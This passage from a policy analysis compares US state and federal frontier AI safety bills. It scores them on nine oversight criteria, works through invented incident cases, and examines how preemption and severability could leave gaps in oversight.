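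The sponsors put CAISI into a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee sent the bill to the full House. Members added a duty to study AI systems that do AI research on their own. But Rep. Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment to authorise funding, and Obernolte withdrew one that would have let CAISI hire enough technical experts, according to House Science Committee Republicans. Members often withdraw amendments to negotiate further, so this does not show that the committee opposed either idea. Still, the bill left committee with more work for CAISI and without the funding or hiring provisions.

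The new Under Secretary's routine work might need fewer people than the list of duties suggests. If the act covered six very large developers and six other large ones, the office would receive 48 internal-use summaries, 12 compliance audits and at least 12 verifier reports a year. If each summary took one week of expert time, each audit two and each verifier report six, the reading would take 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time reviewers. If a team of five spent six weeks a year repeating one assessment at each of the six largest companies, that would take another 180 person-weeks, or about four more people. Lawyers, rule-writers and emergency staff would add to this, but the office would not need hundreds of inspectors.

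A regulator would need people who could find a serious flaw in a developer's tests, and developers would be trying to hire the same people. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times as much. Special hiring authority may therefore matter more than a large headcount.

Congress could fund this with a fee on the 12 companies. Split equally, a $100 million budget would require each to pay $8.3 million a year, about 73 minutes of revenue for the invented developer. A fairer fee would rise with revenue or AI spending. Congress could also start the 180-day period once the Under Secretary has taken office and has funding, and let CAISI run the reporting systems until then. That would delay the rules, but under the current deadline they may be late or rushed anyway.

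### Enforcement so far

New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and California does not appear to have fined a developer under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation into the Hugging Face attack is the most prominent official inquiry.

An earlier complaint shows why such cases are difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, and acknowledged the wording was ambiguous. An outsider could spot the possible violation because the framework was public. But to win, the state would have to persuade a court to reject the company's reading of its own document, and the case could easily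 cost more than the maximum fine of $1 million.

The European Commission does not appear to have used its new power to fine providers of general-purpose models. To impose a fine, it must show that a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or failed to comply with a request from the Commission. Its record with other technology companies suggests that cases will be slow. It opened a formal case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued its first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would lead to a fine in August 2028, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model several times.

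## How to judge the quality of oversight apart from who runs it

People who argue about a frontier AI bill are often answering different questions. Some are asking about its *quality*, which is how good the scheme would be if its office had full authority. Others are asking about *jurisdiction*, which is the choice of government to run it, or about *net effect*, which is whether the public would have more or less protection once the bill had changed other laws. A federal bill could require excellent audits and still reduce protection overall, for example if it cancelled state laws years before its own audits began.

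### What supporters and critics were arguing about

Many of the first objections to the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, were about jurisdiction. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but rejected any attempt to "tie the hands of states". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress stalls. On the other side, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". All three arguments would apply equally well whatever the quality of the federal standard.

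The record supports Carson, since three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none. Houchin's number is far too high for now, and the three laws define catastrophic risk the same way. But the laws already differ on deadlines and audits, and more states may add their own versions.

Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic sponsor, told Hendrix that she would preempt state law "only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard", and that preemption without a meaningful standard would be a moratorium. One safety group argued that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

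Reactions to the FRONTIER Act in July were warmer. *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wants some flaws fixed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits, calls it the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. AVERI judged the bill's quality separately from its net effect. The sponsor's office chose these statements, so they are weak evidence of how common such views were.

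The argument over Anthropic's draft bill in October mixed the questions again. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds that the draft's preemption contradicts the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That is true only if the draft is not a strong law, which is a question of quality. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The second claim concerns net effect, and could be right even if the draft were a good scheme in itself. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft.

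### Existing ways to assess regulation

The best-known general method measures how governments make rules. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes *Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance*, which score countries from 0 to 4 on how well they consult the public, estimate a rule's effects in advance and review the results. A country could score well and still pass a weak AI law. The OECD's 2018 toolkit for inspections comes closer to measuring the quality of oversight, because its criteria include whether inspectors concentrate on the largest risks and have the right skills. But an assessor can apply most of these criteria only after an inspectorate has started work.

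American agencies use Circular A-4, White House guidance on comparing a rule's costs and benefits with a *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the rule. Judging a rule's net effect requires a baseline, but a full cost-benefit analysis of a frontier AI bill would also require the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well.

Several publications, including ones from the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS, compare AI laws directly. Khan examines what each provision of OpenAI's June proposal would take to build and whether it would work. Her method suits a single proposal, but comparing several also requires fixed criteria, like those Stelling and colleagues used for companies' safety frameworks.

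### Nine criteria

To judge quality alone, a reader can set aside preemption and starting dates and treat every text as if it were fully in force and its office had authority over every developer. The table gives two yes-or-no features for each of nine criteria. Each feature is worth one point, so the maximum score is 18. A reader can check each feature in the text without deciding whether the bill is "strong".

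| Criterion | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reaches models used only inside the company | Applies its main duties to a developer that spends billions but has no revenue |
| Information | Requires a report of stolen weights or lost control even if nobody is hurt | Protects employees who report a danger |
| Independent checks | An outsider must check the largest developers regularly | The developer neither chooses nor pays the outsider |
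| Safety standard | An outsider judges risk by a test that the developer did not write | A developer may not release a model that fails |
| Power to stop | The government can block a model in some circumstances | An official can suspend a dangerous model at once |
| Sanctions | Fines for breaking the main duties | Fines that grow with each day or with the company's revenue |
| Capacity | The office has its own source of money | The office can demand evidence from a developer |
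| Ability to adapt | An office can update duties or tests without a new statute | An office can extend the law to models below the original threshold |
| Protection against abuse and excessive cost | The text limits who bears the heaviest duties, or what officials may demand or order | A court must agree before a large fine or a halt |

The last criterion, protection, often conflicts with the others. If a bill lets an official suspend a model immediately, it gains a point for power to stop but loses one for protection because no judge has agreed to the suspension. Without the protection criterion, bills that give the government more power would always score higher.

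### How the six texts score

The FRONTIER Act scores are for the July bill in the U.S. House, and "Risk Evaluation Act" refers to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The figures for fines in Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, come from Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments.

| Criterion | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
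|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Information | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1–2 |
| Independent checks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Power to stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanctions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0–2 |
| Capacity | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0–2 |
| Ability to adapt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0–2 |
| Protection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
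| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **7** | **11** | **10** | **7–15** |

The FRONTIER Act scores highest of the five texts with exact scores, which supports Bullock's praise, but it gets only 11 of 18 points. One of those points is for a safety standard that could allow an enormous risk if the benefits were large enough. Counting features shows whether a bill has a standard, but readers still have to judge whether that standard is sensible.

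The Risk Evaluation Act scores nearly as high with a very different design. The Energy Department would test the models itself, which earns the bill full marks for independent checks, but the bill doesn't require incident reports or set a maximum level of risk for models.

Anthropic's draft gets a range because its scores rest on press reports, which cover only some of its provisions. The reports describe its evaluators, its whistleblower protection and its rule that only a judge may halt a model, but not its thresholds, fines or funding. A spokesperson quoted by CNA said the draft represents the company's June framework. That framework would use revenue or research spending to determine which developers it covers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that its fines would rise with global revenue. If the draft keeps both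 provisions, its range narrows to 10–15.

That range still doesn't show whether the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On the criteria where both scores are certain, the two differ only on power to stop and on protection, in both cases because Anthropic would have the government persuade a judge first. The draft also lists fewer dangers that can justify a halt, which counts against it but isn't reflected in the table.

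### Three invented cases

Scores add up features separately, but an actual emergency may need several of them to work together. Suppose a developer that is large enough for every text's heaviest duties faces each of these problems:

- *An internal model.* Staff discover that an unreleased model can help design a dangerous virus. The company continues to use it for research and has no plans to release it.
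- *Stolen weights.* A thief copies a model's weights. The company finds clear evidence of the theft, but nobody has been hurt.
- *A false report.* The company publishes a claim that experts attacked its filters for 400 hours without success. Its logs show 90 hours and two successful attacks.

| Text | Internal model | Stolen weights | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential summary, normally within three months | No report | An employee could safely report it |
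| RAISE Act | Same | No report | No auditor and no protection for employees |
| SB 315 | Same, and a yearly compliance audit | No report | Auditor or employee |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifier reports at least every six months; Commerce can suspend use if the risk is imminent | Report within 72 hours | Auditor or verifier |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department can demand and test the model but cannot stop its internal use | No report | Government tests might contradict it |
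| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator reports an imminent risk within 72 hours; a judge can suspend use | Unclear from press reports | Evaluator or employee |

The Risk Evaluation Act has a weakness in the case of the internal model, despite its full marks for coverage. The department could confirm that the model was dangerous, but the bill mainly restricts release, and the company does not want to release the model.

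In the case of the stolen weights, only the FRONTIER Act clearly requires a report. But the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could not get the weights back, so the report's value depends on whether someone uses it to warn likely targets or find the thief.

The false report can reverse the ranking. Suppose an employee has a 30% chance of reporting the lie if the law protects them and a 10% chance if it does not, while an auditor or a verifier has a 60% chance of finding it. If these chances are independent, the lie is exposed 30% of the time under SB 53, 10% under the RAISE Act, 72% under SB 315 and 86% under the FRONTIER Act, which has two outside checks. But if the auditor and the verifier rely on the same doctored logs, the second check adds nothing and the FRONTIER Act's figure falls to 64%, lower than SB 315's. The July bill could improve on both by also protecting employees.

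### How much each criterion should count

Weighting the criteria equally is also a choice, and people who disagree about AI will reasonably choose other weights. The next table multiplies the scores for two criteria by four and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Criteria that count four times | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
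| None | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 7–15 |
| Coverage and independent checks | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 13–24 |
| Information and power to stop | 8 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 13 | 13–24 |
| Capacity and protection | 11 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 13–27 |

Someone who thinks the main problem is that developers test their own models would prefer the Risk Evaluation Act. Someone who expects a sudden emergency would choose the FRONTIER Act, and someone who wants a well-equipped office with limited powers would choose New York's law. Anthropic's draft could rank first on any of these priorities if it had every feature that the press reports neither confirm nor rule out.

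Some comparisons don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. SB 315 scores at least as high as California's SB 53 on every criterion, so no set of weights can put SB 53 ahead. A legislator who prefers SB 53 would have to argue for a different criterion, such as lower costs for large developers as well as small ones.

### Where quality depends on jurisdiction

So far the method has treated state and federal offices as interchangeable, which is reasonable for most duties because a state official can read an audit as well as a federal one can. But it is a poor assumption for tests of weapons capabilities, because the federal government holds the classified knowledge and decides who may see it. Even if California copied the Energy Department's testing programme word for word, it could not run the most important tests without that knowledge.

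But the federal advantage is partly theoretical. Khan notes that using classified knowledge to evaluate models requires clearances, data-sharing agreements and cooperation between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form. Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also need clearances.

Having several governments enforce similar rules also makes it more likely that at least one will act on a violation. If three state attorneys general each had an independent 40% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 78%, compared with 40% for a single enforcer. The FRONTIER Act keeps some of this benefit by letting state attorneys general sue, although the U.S. Attorney General can take over their cases.

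Duplication also creates extra work. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to three states, and a federal law without preemption would add a fourth recipient. For companies this large, sending much the same report four times is a minor expense. Conflicting rules would be worse, and would make Houchin's argument for one standard much stronger. For example, one state could require a developer to publish test details that another state told it to keep secret.

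### Floors, ceilings and gaps

Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" alone might lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53's duties, which date from January 2026, would no longer be new in 2027. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws the bill would displace, but a court would start with the text of the statute.

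SB 53's whistleblower protection might survive on other grounds. Section 9 covers disclosures and reports by a *developer*, and an employee who goes to the attorney general is not acting for the developer. The developer might reply that the law still imposes obligations on it in connection with incident reporting.

Section 9 sets no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but several of the federal duties would start later. The table assumes enactment on March 1, 2027.

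| Federal measure | Latest starting date |
|---|---|
| Preemption, transparency reports and emergency orders | March 1, 2027 |
| System for receiving incident reports | August 28, 2027 |
| Safety frameworks and compliance audits | March 1, 2028 |
| Independent verification | A year after the first licence goes to a verifier that can take a client |

If a model escaped in April 2027, California might be unable to enforce its own reporting requirement, and the developer might have no federal system for reporting the escape. Until March 2028, a company could also abandon its published safety framework without breaking state or federal law, so nobody could fine it for doing so. Many companies would probably keep their frameworks, since they published them before any law required it.

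AVERI's proposal would solve this problem by having Congress keep each state duty in place until the matching federal duty is operating. A bill could then displace California's framework rule in March 2028 and its reporting rule whenever the federal reporting system opens. Khan warns of a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal, which could preempt state law years before the government has working tests.

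The June draft addressed a different danger, that Congress might preempt the states and then never improve its own law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's audit and transparency duties and its freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan told Hendrix that this deadline would force Congress to review whether the policy was working. The FRONTIER Act dropped the deadline, which gives auditors and developers more certainty but makes a mistaken ceiling harder to remove.

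A floor, like the one in Trahan's revised version, avoids most of these problems, but someone would have to decide which state laws are weaker than the federal one. The Illinois act protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not, but it requires stolen weights to be reported only after an injury. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the entire Illinois act, including its better provisions. Congress should therefore require courts to compare the laws one duty at a time.

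### If a court strikes down the federal duties

A developer might challenge the federal duties in court and win. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking California from requiring online businesses to report how their services might harm children. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A developer could make a similar argument against a duty to publish its opinion of a model's risks.

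The July bill does not specify what would then happen to preemption. Under the doctrine of *severability*, judges who find one part of a federal law unconstitutional usually keep the rest if it can operate alone and Congress would probably have wanted it to. A court might therefore strike down the transparency duties but leave the ban on state transparency laws in force, so neither the federal government nor the states could require a report.

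An ordinary severability clause could make this outcome more likely, because courts applying one normally keep the rest of a law in force when they strike down part of it. Congress needs a clause that restores the states' authority over a subject whenever the federal duties on that subject cannot be enforced.

The linking clause would help less if a court objected to compulsory reports in general, because the state laws would probably fall for the same reason. It would help more if the defect were purely federal, for example if a court held that the Under Secretary's appointment was unconstitutional and blocked that office's rules. California's attorney general would not have that problem, but without a linking clause, section 9 could still prevent the state from acting.

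### How a better law can leave less oversight

To estimate a bill's net effect, compare all the laws that would be in force after it passes with those that would exist otherwise. Excluding protection, which limits government power instead of adding to it, the three state laws together have 7 of the 16 possible features, and the FRONTIER Act has 10. If the Act were a floor, so that the best state features survived, the total would be 12. On paper, then, even the July bill with its ceiling would leave more oversight than the states provide now.

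That comparison assumes the new office works. Suppose state laws catch 30% of serious violations. A federal scheme would catch 50% if it worked, but there is a 50% chance that it never gets enough money or staff to catch any. The table compares this scheme with a much weaker federal law that reliably catches 10% and leaves state laws in place. It assumes that the federal and state governments catch violations independently of each other.

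| Federal law | Effect on state law | Chance of catching a serious violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | States continue | 30% |
| Strong scheme that may fail | Replaces it | 25% |
| Weak, reliable scheme | Leaves it in place | 37% |
| Strong scheme that may fail | Leaves it in place | 47.5% |

The strong scheme with a ceiling does worst, although it is by far the best law when it works. It would need more than a 60% chance of working to improve on the states alone. A sponsor can raise that chance with funding and realistic deadlines, or remove the danger by choosing a floor instead.

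The baseline also has to include likely changes in state law. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed a law without them, and a federal ceiling would prevent the next state from going further. But state protection could shrink. New York weakened its law before it took effect, and the Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws. Someone who expects those challenges to succeed has more reason to accept a ceiling than someone who expects several more states to copy Illinois.

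Preemption can also remove laws that have little to do with catastrophe. Trahan's office told Saxena that the June draft would have preempted parts of a law on marking AI-generated content, as well as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption would probably leave both in place.

A federal law can also displace federal powers. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from acting to halt a model, and Commerce would need a judge's order. In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models within days, without going to court. So Hashim is probably right that the draft would make some models harder to stop. How much protection the public would lose depends on whether the June order was lawful and well founded, which is hard to judge because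 the government never published it.
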